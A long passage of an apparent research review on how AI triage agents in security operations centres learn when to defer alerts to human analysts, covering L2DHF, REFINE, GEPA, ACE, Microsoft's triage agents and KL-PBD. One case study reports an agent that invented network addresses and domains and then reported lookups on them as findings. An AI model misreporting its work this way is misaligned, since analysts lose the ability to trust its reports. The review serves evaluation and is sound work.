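The reward also penalizes the agent whenever analysts confirm a priority, although most worthwhile reviews leave the priority unchanged. When analysts correct a priority, the reward depends only on the correct priority, not on how far off the classifiers' rating was. The agent gets the same reward of 9 for catching a critical alert whether the classifiers rated it high, in which case analysts would probably have seen it soon anyway, or normal, in which case they might never have seen it.

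### How the agent learns

The deferral agent uses Q-learning, which estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. This value is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected afterwards. L2DHF calculates it with a small neural network that takes the state vector and outputs one value for accepting and one for deferring. The agent normally chooses the action with the higher value.

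After each decision, the system saves the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It trains the network on random batches of 64 saved decisions, adjusting the network to bring its estimates closer to the rewards received. L2DHF uses a variant called a dueling double deep Q-network. The "double" modification reduces overestimation of values, and the "dueling" modification separates the value of a state from the advantage of each action within it, which speeds up learning.

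The agent also has to try actions that look worse, or it might never learn that deferring a certain kind of alert works better. L2DHF chooses at random 75% of the time at the start and about 7% of the time by the end of the 12-week test. Random choices are harmless in a simulation, but in a live centre some would leave real attacks with the wrong priority.

The task may not need reinforcement learning. The priority of one alert has little effect on the next, apart from using the analyst's time and adding to the store, whereas each choice in the driving experiment affected what the driver faced next. A supervised model could estimate the chance of error from the same state vector, and ordinary code could apply the thresholds. Jalalvand and colleagues did not test this simpler alternative.

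### Twelve simulated weeks

The test of L2DHF used two public collections of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. The simulation ran for 2,016 hours with an average of 400 alerts an hour, or about 806,000 in total. One analyst spent 48 minutes of each hour on reviews. Reviewing an alert took 4.5 minutes if it was critical, 3.5 if high, 2 if medium, 1.5 if low and 1 if normal. L2DHF processed the alerts in the order of priority assigned by the classifiers, and any left when the analyst's time ran out kept that priority.

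The main comparisons were with the classifiers alone and with a voting rule that deferred an alert when fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed. Jalalvand and colleagues call this rule "learning to defer," but its threshold was fixed.

The table gives the share of alerts with the correct priority. The last column uses the published counts to combine the alerts that the deferral agent processed with those it did not. The voting rule's figures also cover all alerts.

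| Dataset and severity | Classifiers alone | Voting rule | L2DHF, processed alerts | Share processed | L2DHF, all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, critical | 84% | 86% | 98% | 99.7% | 98% |
| UNSW-NB15, high | 92% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| UNSW-NB15, medium | 95% | 96% | 99% | 80% | 98% |
| UNSW-NB15, low | 39% | 50% | 93% | 75% | 79% |
| CICIDS2017, critical | 62% | 60% | 100% | 63% | 86% |
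| CICIDS2017, high | 93% | 94% | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| CICIDS2017, medium | 72% | 75% | 99% | 33% | 81% |

On UNSW-NB15, L2DHF gave the wrong priority to 197 critical alerts, compared with 1,154 for the voting rule and 1,344 for the classifiers alone. It still rated nearly all of those 197 alerts high priority. On high-priority alerts, L2DHF made 167 errors, the voting rule 618 and the classifiers alone 921. The classifiers had identified every normal alert correctly, so Jalalvand and colleagues excluded those from review, which left the analyst enough time for almost all the serious ones.

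But L2DHF also used more of the analyst's time than the voting rule, which deferred very few alerts on this dataset. A rule requiring all four classifiers to agree would have deferred more alerts and probably caught more errors. Without a comparison at the same number of reviews, it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning which alerts to defer.

### The critical alerts left unprocessed

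The main reported result for CICIDS2017 is a gain of 60% to 67% in accuracy on critical alerts. These gains are relative. L2DHF scored 100%, compared with 62.4% for the classifiers and 60% for the voting rule. The 100% covers only the 348 critical alerts (63% of the total) that the deferral agent processed. The other 205 kept the priority the classifiers gave them. If the classifiers were right on 62.4% of those, L2DHF was right on about 476 of all 553 critical alerts, or 86%.

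Even 86% may be too high, because Jalalvand and colleagues applied the classifiers' average accuracy to the unprocessed alerts, which are not a typical sample after L2DHF's sorting. When the classifiers mistake a critical alert for normal, it goes to the back of the hour's queue. On CICIDS2017, L2DHF left about 363 alerts unprocessed in an average hour, so it would seldom have reached these misclassified alerts.

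The paper's comparison of errors on this dataset lists 21 critical alerts that the classifiers wrongly rated normal. Over the whole test, the classifiers got about 208 critical alerts wrong, almost exactly the number of critical alerts that the agent never processed. If these were mostly the same alerts, L2DHF's perfect score came from alerts that the classifiers already rated correctly. Its accuracy over all critical alerts would then be about 63%, almost no better than without deferral.

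The error counts on this dataset have a similar problem. L2DHF reduced the number of wrongly prioritised high alerts from 249 to 4, but that comparison covers only the tenth or so of alerts that L2DHF managed to process. Over the whole queue, including normal alerts, the voting rule assigned the correct priority about 96% of the time, compared with 94% for L2DHF. L2DHF was better on serious alerts, which matter more, while the voting rule corrected more false alarms.

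Agents that consider alerts in order of predicted severity are bad at finding attacks that were rated too low. A centre could reserve some review time for alerts rated normal, especially when similar past cases suggest that the rating is wrong.

### Why deferrals fell on one dataset

On UNSW-NB15, L2DHF deferred an average of 16 alerts an hour in the first 500 hours and 10 in the last 500, a fall of 37%. This may be partly because the agent learned when it didn't need to defer to the analyst.

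At the same time, the store of validated alerts grew, so more repeated alerts could bypass the agent. Random choices also fell from about 38% of the agent's decisions in the first 500 hours to 8% in the last 500, going by the published formula. If half the random choices were deferrals, the agent would have deferred less often even without learning anything. Jalalvand and colleagues do not separate these effects, but they could by freezing the trained agent and running it again without random choices.

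On CICIDS2017, deferrals stayed at 13 an hour throughout. The analyst's time limited deferrals, so an agent that stopped deferring one harmless alert could defer another instead. The voting rule deferred 16 an hour, but this was not necessarily more work, because it sent the analyst more normal alerts, which take only a minute each.

### Correct labels in place of an analyst

The test of L2DHF used a simulated analyst. When L2DHF deferred an alert, the simulation returned the correct priority from the dataset as the analyst's answer.

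Jalalvand and colleagues defend this as an established substitute for real analysts. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of answers, and an experiment lasting weeks would take skilled analysts away from their work. Realistic data is also scarce because organisations keep their alerts confidential. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that real analysts make mistakes and that L2DHF would store a wrong answer with no way to revise it.

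The defence is persuasive for an early test of the learning method, because there would be little point in asking analysts to train an agent that could not find the classifiers' errors even with perfect answers. But perfect answers also remove much of what makes deferral difficult. The simulated analyst is never wrong, so the classifiers can't do better than the analyst on any alert. Every answer also arrives in time to train the agent, whereas a real investigation may still be open when the next similar alert appears.

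The labels also leave out local knowledge. The priorities are based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating the severity of software weaknesses, and the researchers removed the source and destination addresses. An agent trained on this data could not learn that a remote-control tool is acceptable on file servers but forbidden on the payroll server, because it would not know which server was involved.

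Real queues contain many alerts of that kind. In the large centre mentioned earlier, where about 0.01% of alerts were linked to true attacks, 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business explanation, according to measurements cited in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). Another 27% were failed attack attempts. In the L2DHF test, about 11% of the alerts in one dataset and 20% in the other represented threats.

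Better data is becoming available. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, 2026) provides 9,980 incidents from 499 organisations' queues, with priorities derived from experts' judgements. A simulation based on these priorities would still need to represent disagreement and delay, but its output would at least reflect how people rank incidents.

For now, AACT provides better evidence about a working centre than L2DHF. Ndichu and colleagues also rank field evidence above public benchmarks and simulations. They made an exception to their rule for preprints to include L2DHF in their survey, because they considered its method clear and directly relevant.

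### Reinforcement learning on real verdicts

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, tested reinforcement learning on alerts that real analysts had judged. They trained a policy on 270 days of data and tested it on 74,909 alerts from the following 90 days. About half of the test alerts were threats.

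The results depend heavily on whether one counts clusters of alerts or individual alerts. Many alerts were identical in the features used, so the researchers grouped them into 503 clusters. When the policy ranked these clusters, no harmless alerts appeared until about the 300th. But when the researchers ranked individual alerts, half of the policy's top 10,487 were harmless, and its overall ranking was slightly worse than random. They argue that ties between identical alerts make this second result misleading. Still, analysts would review individual alerts, so the good result for clusters is weak evidence that the policy would save them time.

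A single field from the SIEM, the log-collection system, predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. A fixed rule produces this field, so it does not directly copy the verdicts. But Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that someone may have used past verdicts to update the SIEM's classifications. Analysts may also tend to accept the SIEM's label.

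In either case, a policy could reproduce the verdicts accurately while learning little beyond what the SIEM already provides. A centre can check for this before training by measuring how well each field alone predicts the verdicts. If one field predicts nearly all of them, the useful training examples are the cases in which the analysts' verdicts differed from that field's prediction.

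## Can analysts' corrections be turned into written instructions for the agent?

AACT and L2DHF turn analysts' decisions into numbers inside a model, which nobody in the centre can read or edit directly. An agent built on a language model also has written instructions, which a centre can improve without retraining the model. A language model reads the cases the agent got wrong, along with the analysts' answers, and rewrites the instructions to prevent similar mistakes. Unlike Elastic's agent, this one doesn't have to look up old cases for every alert, because its instructions already contain the lessons.

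### How one correction becomes a rule

Suppose the agent escalates an alert because an administrator ran a remote-control tool on a file server on a Sunday night. An analyst closes the alert and writes, "Routine maintenance, the team allows this." A language model might turn that note into a rule:

*Close remote-control alerts if the administrator's account ran the tool on a Sunday night.*

The rule corrects the mistake and would prevent many others like it, but it is too broad. It also covers the payroll server, where the team has agreed that nobody may use the tool, and an intruder who steals the administrator's password and waits until Sunday. A safer rule states its limits:

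*Close the alert only if the administrator's account ran the tool on a file server, on a Sunday night, from the administrator's own computer. Escalate if any of these facts is missing. Always escalate if the tool ran on the payroll server.*

The analyst's note does not mention the payroll server, because the analyst was explaining a single case. The model could add that exception only after reading last spring's ticket. The model therefore needs many cases at once, and the centre needs to test each new rule on old cases before the agent uses it.

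### Two general methods, GEPA and ACE

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes a method that improves an agent's instructions by trial and error. The agent attempts a few tasks, and a language model reads its reasoning, its score and any written feedback, then proposes new instructions. If the new instructions score better on the same tasks, GEPA tests them on a larger set and adds them to a pool. The pool keeps versions that are the best on at least one task, even if their average is lower, because they may contain a lesson the others lack. At the end, GEPA returns the version with the best average score.

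The written feedback can include people's explanations, so an analyst's closing note would be a natural input. GEPA also needs relatively few examples. On six general tasks, none in security, it outperformed a leading reinforcement learning method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer practice runs.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different method, ACE, which keeps the instructions as a list of short items. Each item has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. A language model writes new items, and ordinary code merges them into the list without rewriting the rest. This protects against what the researchers call context collapse. In one test of an older method, a model rewrote its instructions in full and cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no added instructions.

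Both methods depend on good feedback. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on labelling financial documents. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the system received the correct answer after each example, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, self-review made verdicts worse partly because the agents often reinterpreted the same evidence instead of finding more. An analyst's correction, by contrast, gives the agent information it did not have.

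### How REFINE writes and tests instructions

*REFINE*, by Chen, Long and Wang (2026) of Baidu and East China Normal University, adapts these ideas to security alerts. The researchers define a threat as an alert that an analyst escalated, and they treat missing one as unacceptable when REFINE chooses instructions.

REFINE begins with 100 past alerts of one type and the analysts' decisions on them. A language model reads them all and writes a first draft of the instructions, which covers the main principles, the order of checks, lessons from past cases, and unusual situations. The prompt requires evidence that rules out a threat before the agent may close an alert. It also requires every rule for closing alerts to state when it applies, when it does not, and what to do if it conflicts with signs of an attack. The Sunday rule, as first written, would not meet that requirement.

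The agent then triages the past alerts using the draft, and REFINE picks five of them. It takes missed threats first, then harmless alerts that the agent escalated, and finally correct decisions. A language model reads the agent's reasoning on these five alerts and revises the instructions. It can do this up to three times for each group of five. REFINE builds on a revision only if it raises recall or accuracy on the five alerts without lowering recall.

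A revision must catch every threat among the five alerts before REFINE tests it on all 100. REFINE keeps some versions that miss a threat elsewhere in the set, because one more edit might fix them. When the search ends, REFINE rejects every version that missed any past threat and chooses the most accurate of the rest. If none remains, analysts continue to triage all the alerts themselves.

One run on alerts about stolen Windows credentials shows why the gate is needed. The first draft caught all eight past threats but also escalated 44 of the 92 harmless alerts. A revision added a rule for trusted software, which raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but missed two of the eight threats. Two later revisions handled their five alerts correctly, but accuracy on the full set fell to 22% and 21%. The final version required the agent to escalate software that had a valid signature but lacked other identifying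 information. It caught all eight threats with 91% accuracy. REFINE rejected a version with 94% accuracy because it missed one threat.

The gate is even more important because the score that guides the search rises by three points when the agent closes a harmless alert instead of escalating it, but by only two when it catches a threat instead of missing it. Without the gate, REFINE could select instructions that save analysts time but miss attacks.

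Testing the agent's decisions is also more reliable than checking whether the instructions sound sensible. In the SOCpilot study, adding a centre's rules to the prompt made one model break them more often. REFINE would detect this if it made the agent miss a threat in the past cases.

### Renewing the instructions

Chen and colleagues propose that when the instructions become outdated, the search for new ones should start again from recent cases. A new search would begin if a sample of closed alerts contained any missed threat, or if accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, for example to more than two standard deviations below its recent average.

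REFINE does not carry old cases into the new search. The researchers reasonably point out that an address once linked to an attack may no longer need escalation after the company has blocked it. But last spring's payroll ticket would also disappear from the set. If no recent case involved the payroll server, the new instructions could omit the exception and still pass the gate. A centre could avoid this by keeping a short list of lasting exceptions and testing every new version against them.

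The experiment did not test renewal. It produced instructions from one period and applied them unchanged to a later one.

### Results on four types of alert

The alerts came from a large company's security operations centre. They covered phishing emails, suspicious programs running on a machine (host-process alerts), attempts to steal stored Windows credentials (NTLM-hash alerts), and possible communication between an infected machine and an attacker (command-and-control alerts). For each of these four types, the researchers used 100 past alerts to write the instructions and 150 later ones to test them.

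The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that a company can host itself, because the alert data could not leave the organisation. The uninstructed agent used the same model without learned instructions. GEPA, ACE and REFINE were each limited to 1,000 triage attempts per alert type, enough for at most ten tests on all 100 past alerts. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Alert type | Method | Past accuracy | Past recall | Later accuracy | Later recall |
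|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Uninstructed | 55.0% | 98.7% | 49.0% | 97.7% |
| Phishing | GEPA | 76.7% | 86.7% | 72.7% | 84.7% |
| Phishing | ACE | 89.3% | 92.7% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| Phishing | REFINE | 78.0% | 100% | 63.0% | 100% |
| Host-process | Uninstructed | 66.0% | 81.3% | 72.0% | 77.3% |
| Host-process | GEPA | 84.3% | 80.3% | 73.0% | 49.0% |
| Host-process | ACE | 98.7% | 99.2% | 75.3% | 58.0% |
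| Host-process | REFINE | 76.3% | 100% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| NTLM-hash | Uninstructed | 21.7% | 92.0% | 54.7% | 82.7% |
| NTLM-hash | GEPA | 92.0% | 79.3% | 87.3% | 49.0% |
| NTLM-hash | ACE | 99.3% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 91.7% |
| NTLM-hash | REFINE | 90.7% | 100% | 53.7% | 100% |
| Command-and-control | Uninstructed | 91.7% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Command-and-control | GEPA | 96.3% | 81.3% | 98.7% | 93.3% |
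| Command-and-control | ACE | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Command-and-control | REFINE | 99.0% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |

REFINE has perfect recall on past alerts because the gate rejects anything less, so only the later alerts test how well it performs on new ones. On these, REFINE had the highest recall for all four alert types, although ACE and the uninstructed agent tied with it on command-and-control alerts.

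Accuracy alone would be a poor guide. Of the 150 later NTLM-hash alerts, 131 were harmless, so closing all 150 unread would be 87.3% accurate, exactly GEPA's score. Recall can mislead too, since escalating everything gives perfect recall. On the later phishing alerts, escalating everything would be 44% accurate. REFINE reached 63% by closing about 28 of the 84 harmless alerts without missing a threat, so it did reduce analysts' work.

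On later host-process alerts, REFINE's recall fell from 100% to 80.7%, so it missed about 12 of 60 threats. It caught only about two more than the uninstructed agent. GEPA and ACE missed about 31 and 25, so their instructions were much worse than none for finding threats. Rules that fit past alerts well can evidently lead an agent to wrongly close later ones.

REFINE closed about 80 host-process alerts, so roughly 15% of its closures were wrong, far above the 1% break-even point at the earlier prices. But the researchers included as many threats as they could find, so the share of wrong closures would be lower in an ordinary queue. At the same error rates and prices, closing these alerts would be worthwhile only if threats made up less than about 4% of the queue.

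REFINE had the opposite problem on later NTLM-hash alerts. It caught all 19 threats, while the uninstructed agent missed about three. But it closed about 62 of the 131 harmless alerts, compared with about 66 for the uninstructed agent, and its overall accuracy was no better (53.7% versus 54.7%). The instructions therefore made the agent safer but didn't save analysts any time.

Chen and colleagues trace this loss of accuracy to new software. About 88% of the harmless NTLM-hash alerts in the later period came from programs that did not appear in the past cases. The agent closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. Sending harmless alerts from unfamiliar software to an analyst is a sensible mistake, and recent examples could help correct it. The missed host-process threats matter more, but the researchers do not give a comparable explanation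 for them.

### How much do the perfect scores prove?

The calculation for clean precedents also works for threats caught without a miss. After n catches in a row, the 95% lower bound on the agent's true recall is 0.05^(1/n). For the 19 later NTLM-hash threats, the bound is 85%, so an agent that misses about one threat in seven could still have caught them all. For the five later command-and-control threats, the bound is only 55%. Catching all 66 phishing threats gives a stronger bound of 96%. To raise the bound to 99%, the agent would have to catch 299 threats without a miss.

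All three runs used the same alerts, so repeating the experiment added no new threats. The bounds would be lower still if several alerts came from the same attack. The past NTLM-hash set had only eight threats, so a rule that misses one attack in ten would pass the gate there about 43% of the time, even without selection among versions. A centre that wants a dependable gate may need to collect threats over a much longer period than harmless alerts.

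### Which parts of REFINE help?

In this experiment, GEPA and ACE were optimized for accuracy, which counts a missed threat and an unnecessary escalation as equally bad. So the comparison partly shows that systems do better on recall when they are set up to protect it. To check whether ACE had found safe instructions but failed to select them, Chen and colleagues applied REFINE's final gate to ACE's candidates. No phishing candidate passed in any run. Host-process candidates passed in two of three runs, but their recall on later alerts averaged only 57.5%. The gate is therefore not enough by itself, and REFINE's search method seems to matter too.

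A fairer comparison would have given GEPA a score with a heavy penalty for missed threats. Chen and colleagues argue against such penalties because one edit can change recall abruptly, but they did not test one. Their argument is plausible for the search, where a heavy penalty could lead to discarding versions that need only one more correction. It is less convincing for the final choice, because if the penalty for one missed threat exceeds any possible gain in accuracy, the best-scoring version is the one the gate would choose.

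The researchers also removed parts of REFINE and repeated the search on past host-process alerts.

| What they removed | Accuracy | Recall | Runs with a version that passed the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.3% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| First draft from all cases | 78.3% | 93.3% | 0 of 3 |
| Choosing missed threats first | 80.7% | 93.3% | 0 of 3 |
| Both of these | 80.3% | 81.7% | 0 of 3 |
| Repeated revision and the gate | 79.0% | 97.5% | 1 of 3 |
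| All of these | 69.3% | 80.8% | 0 of 3 |

Every part seems to help REFINE find instructions that catch all the past threats within its budget. The test removed repeated revision and the gate together, so their separate effects are unknown. The test also covered only past alerts, so we can't tell which parts prevented further misses on later alerts, where the complete system missed almost a fifth of host-process threats. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, also reached perfect recall on all four past sets, with accuracy between 84% and 100%, but the researchers did not report its results on later alerts.

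### Short instructions or long ones?

REFINE's final instructions were about 4,100 to 7,600 tokens long, while ACE's were 18,000 to 58,000. Chen and colleagues blame ACE's growing list for its higher running costs and its poor results on later alerts. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because ACE also lacked REFINE's protection against missed threats. ACE's shortest list worked very well, but it was for command-and-control alerts, which were also the easiest type.

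Zhang and colleagues defend long instructions, arguing that language models can find the relevant parts of a detailed document and that shortening it can remove the unusual cases that matter. Providers can also store the repeated part of a prompt and charge less for reusing it. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reduced the cost of ACE's input by 82.6%.

Cost is therefore a weak reason to keep the instructions short. A better reason is that short instructions are easier for analysts to review. At roughly three words for every four tokens, REFINE's shortest instructions are about 3,000 words and ACE's longest are over 40,000. An analyst can read 3,000 words and notice that the Sunday rule omits the payroll server. Few analysts would find the same gap in 40,000 words, especially if the text changed every month. A centre that prefers ACE's longer list could have analysts review only the items that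 change.

### Plain-language corrections in Microsoft's products

Commercial products let analysts write corrections themselves. Microsoft documents this feature for its Security Alert Triage Agent, an extended version of its earlier Phishing Triage Agent. The agent closes alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst. It covers some cloud and identity alerts but accepts corrections only for email and collaboration alerts.

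To correct a verdict, an analyst changes the classification and explains why. The explanation goes into an audit record and affects later alerts only if the analyst chooses to teach the agent with it. If so, the software turns the explanation into a lesson and shows it to the analyst before saving it. The software also checks whether the lesson is relevant and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. The agent later uses the lesson as supporting evidence when it assesses similar emails, so the lesson can influence a verdict but doesn't determine it. An administrator can reject a lesson that proves harmful.

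The documentation shows with examples how easily a correction can be too vague or too broad. It recommends naming the one company that may send file-sharing emails instead of referring to "authorized providers". It also warns against "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing," which would produce too many threat verdicts. An overly broad lesson about which emails are safe would be more dangerous. If an analyst writes that emails from the company's benefits provider are safe, the lesson might also cover an email from an attacker who has taken over an account there.

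The preview gives the analyst a chance to notice such problems, but the documentation doesn't describe testing new lessons on past emails. A lesson can agree with all earlier feedback and still cause the agent to miss an attack that nobody has written about. A test like REFINE's gate would be a natural improvement, since a centre already has old emails with analysts' verdicts.

Microsoft's documentation for the Phishing Triage Agent states that feedback makes the agent more accurate over time, but gives no figures. The agent's performance page shows its daily activity, average time to triage an alert and use of computing capacity, none of which shows whether lessons improve verdicts. A centre could measure this by running the agent on the same later emails with and without the lessons.

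*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the best published test of the agent, a Microsoft trial that did not involve feedback. In the trial, 167 security analysts each classified 25 emails from a set of 93. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. That figure assumes that analysts review only the emails the agent classifies as malicious and that the agent makes no mistakes. The agent made none on the original set, but that set had only 11 malicious emails. Under less favourable assumptions, including 80% precision and recall for the agent, the ratio was 3.1.

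According to Bono, 80% is close to what Microsoft measured on large internal samples. At that recall, the agent would close one in five malicious emails that employees report, so lessons have plenty of room to improve it. But analysts may fail to supply those lessons, because an analyst who accepts a wrong verdict has no correction to write. When the researchers deliberately showed analysts wrong "not malicious" verdicts, the analysts left 46% of them uncorrected, whereas analysts without the agent missed 17% of the same kind of email.

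### Learning when to ask

Microsoft's lessons concern whether an email is malicious, and REFINE's instructions concern whether to close or escalate an alert. Neither system has a separate output for requesting help. Corrections could also teach an agent to recognise when it needs help. For example, an analyst might write, "You could not have known this from the logs. Ask the payroll team next time." Under the resulting rule, the agent would defer when a case depends on an agreement with that team, whatever verdict it had reached.

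In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) propose something close to turning analysts' corrections into written instructions. Their agent would work as an apprentice and use analysts' feedback on comparable situations to recognise when it needs human expertise. They expect written corrections to miss much of what analysts know, because analysts often cannot put it into words. A researcher working inside the centre would therefore observe the analysts, record the context of their decisions and remove misleading exchanges before the agent learns from the rest.

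Their case study tested only the first part of this idea. An agent using a model with about 20 billion parameters investigated ten real tickets from a university's centre, and the researchers compared its work with a manual investigation. The agent found relevant threat intelligence for eight tickets. For the other two, it invented details such as network addresses and domain names, then looked them up with its tools and reported the results. Ten tickets are too few to estimate how often this would happen. The prototype also did not adapt to analysts' corrections, so the study did not test whether an agent can learn from them when to ask for help.

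## What can the agent learn when analysts check only the cases it sends them?

Override rates, trained models and written instructions all depend on analysts' feedback. An agent gets no feedback on the alerts it closes automatically, so it learns only about the cases it was already unsure of.

### How an agent stays wrong

Suppose a centre adds a detection rule that fires when an account starts forwarding its mail to an outside address, and one in 20 of these alerts is a real attack. The agent sends the first ten to an analyst. There is a 60% chance that all ten are harmless. If they are, a policy that uses the average so far estimates the threat rate as zero and closes every later alert of this kind. With 200 such alerts a month, it closes about ten attacks a month, and its record still shows ten harmless alerts out of ten because analysts don't check the alerts it closes.

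If the agent overestimates the threat rate, it keeps sending alerts to analysts, and their answers correct the estimate. For example, if two of the first ten alerts are attacks, the agent estimates a rate of 20%, and later answers gradually bring that down to the true rate of 5%. The agent gets answers only for the cases it sends, a problem researchers call selective feedback.

The problem gets worse if the centre stores every automatic closure as a case nobody objected to, because the forwarding alerts then add 200 apparent agreements a month to its precedents. Turcotte and colleagues left AACT's own closures out of its training data for this reason.

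People who maintain detection rules have a similar problem. When a rule produces too many false alarms, they add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* traces nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique, so nobody seems to have reviewed the riskiest ones first. Many of these exclusions may still be right, but nobody is responsible for removing them, and the rules produce no alerts on excluded cases that could show which exclusions are wrong.

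Feedback also arrives late. If 30 forwarding alerts come in before an analyst has opened the first, the agent has to decide on all 30 without feedback on any of them. Sending them all lengthens the queue, which delays feedback further. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that the agent's decisions cause this delay, so a learning method can't treat it as a fixed lag.

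### A threshold that moves with the queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models an agent whose feedback is selective and delayed. At most one case arrives in each round. The agent produces an answer and a confidence level, such as the number of matching answers in 20 attempts. The true accuracy at each level is unknown at the start. When 18 of the 20 answers agree, the agent might be right 95% of the time, or only 70%.

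The policy then accepts the answer or puts the case in a queue for an expert. The queue has a maximum length, and when it is full the agent must decide alone. The policy incurs a penalty of E for each wrong answer it accepts, a fixed penalty for each review, and a penalty in each round for every case in the queue. It gets feedback on whether an answer was right only after an expert reviews the case.

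For a policy that already knows the accuracy of each level, Saketos and colleagues prove that the best rule is to defer when

accuracy < 1 − M/E.

M is the full cost of adding one more case to the queue, including the cost of the review and the expected cost of delaying later cases or leaving no room for them. The rule is the same as the fixed-cost rule, except that M replaces R, so the threshold changes with the length of the queue.

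Suppose an error carries a penalty of 100. In a quiet hour, M might be 5, and the agent defers if its accuracy at that confidence level is below 95%. When the queue is long, M might be 30, and it defers only below 70%. The agent therefore sends a verdict with 85% accuracy to a person in the quiet hour but not when the queue is long. In one of the simulations, the threshold was 87.5% when the experts could clear a case every round. When they could clear only one every five rounds, the threshold averaged 27% and the share of correct answers fell from 99% to 77%.

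Lowering the threshold when the queue is long makes sense if errors do little harm, but it would be dangerous for possible break-ins. An attacker could set off hundreds of noisy alerts, fill the queue and wait for the threshold to drop. A large E limits this danger. If E is 10,000 instead of 100, raising M from 5 to 30 lowers the threshold only from 99.95% to 99.7%. Queue length should therefore matter a good deal for junk email and hardly at all for the payroll server, provided the centre gives them different values of E, but the model uses a single value. The model also forces the agent to accept its own answer when the queue is full, whereas a real centre can leave an alert open until the next shift.

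### Asking more while evidence is thin

The agent still has to learn the accuracies. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm called KL-PBD, where PBD stands for pessimistic Bellman deferral. For each confidence level, it calculates the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far, then applies the threshold rule as if that were the true accuracy. This estimate is zero for a level with no reviews, so the agent defers cases at that level as long as the queue is short enough.

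The "KL" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a supposed accuracy fits the observed record. If an expert has confirmed all N of the agent's answers at one level, the cautious estimate is

e^(−(log T + log log T)/N),

where T is the number of rounds the system will run. For 100,000 rounds, the estimates are as follows.

| Reviews, all confirming the agent | Cautious estimate of accuracy |
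|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 40 | 71% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 273 | 95% |
| 1,389 | 99% |

With a threshold of 95%, the agent would keep deferring cases at this level until experts had confirmed 273 answers in a row. With a threshold of 70%, 40 confirmed answers would be enough. An ordinary 95% confidence bound would reach 95% accuracy after only 59. The extra caution is reasonable because the algorithm checks its estimate repeatedly, and one lucky streak could make the agent stop deferring these cases, which would end the feedback permanently. For the mail-forwarding alerts, ten harmless cases would give an estimate of 25%, so the agent would keep deferring them.

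Saketos and colleagues measure success by regret, the extra loss compared with a policy given every accuracy from the start and run on the same queue. If the accuracies are clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so going from 10,000 cases to 100,000 adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In the worst case it grows roughly with the square root, so 100 times as many cases produce about ten times the regret, and regret per case still shrinks. Regret increases with the number of confidence levels, because each needs its own evidence. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

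A policy can have low regret and still perform poorly, because regret compares it with the best policy that uses the same confidence levels. If those levels are poor indicators of which answers are wrong, even that best policy will defer the wrong cases.

### Results on mathematics and medical questions

The experiments tested small Qwen language models on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical examination questions (MedMCQA). The dataset's correct answer stood in for the expert, who could review about 35 of every 100 questions. A wrong answer counted as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.25. The table gives the regret after 100,000 questions for a model with four billion parameters, so a regret of 100 is equivalent to 100 extra wrong answers.

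| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Same rule with the average accuracy so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Same rule, taking the agreement rate as the accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| A learning method that ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Under selective feedback, the policy that used the average so far performed inconsistently. In 100 runs with one smaller model on NuminaMath, its final regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. On every combination of model and dataset, the runs that deferred least tended to do worst, because after an early lucky streak the policy stopped requesting the reviews that would have shown the streak was luck.

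Treating the agreement rate as the probability that the answer was right worked tolerably well in mathematics. On NuminaMath it beat KL-PBD, which was more cautious than necessary. It failed on the medical questions, where the model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers agreed. The policy that ignored the queue did very badly on two of the three datasets, but ignoring the queue was fairly harmless on GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time and seldom needed help. In a separate test on the medical questions, that policy's disadvantage almost vanished when the expert could answer immediately.

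### What the model leaves out

These results depend on three assumptions that fail in a security operations centre. They assume that experts are always right and that nobody is trying to get a wrong answer accepted. They also assume that cases are independent and come from an unchanging mix, but one intrusion can set off dozens of related alerts, and new alerts may not resemble old ones, which is also a problem for conformal thresholds.

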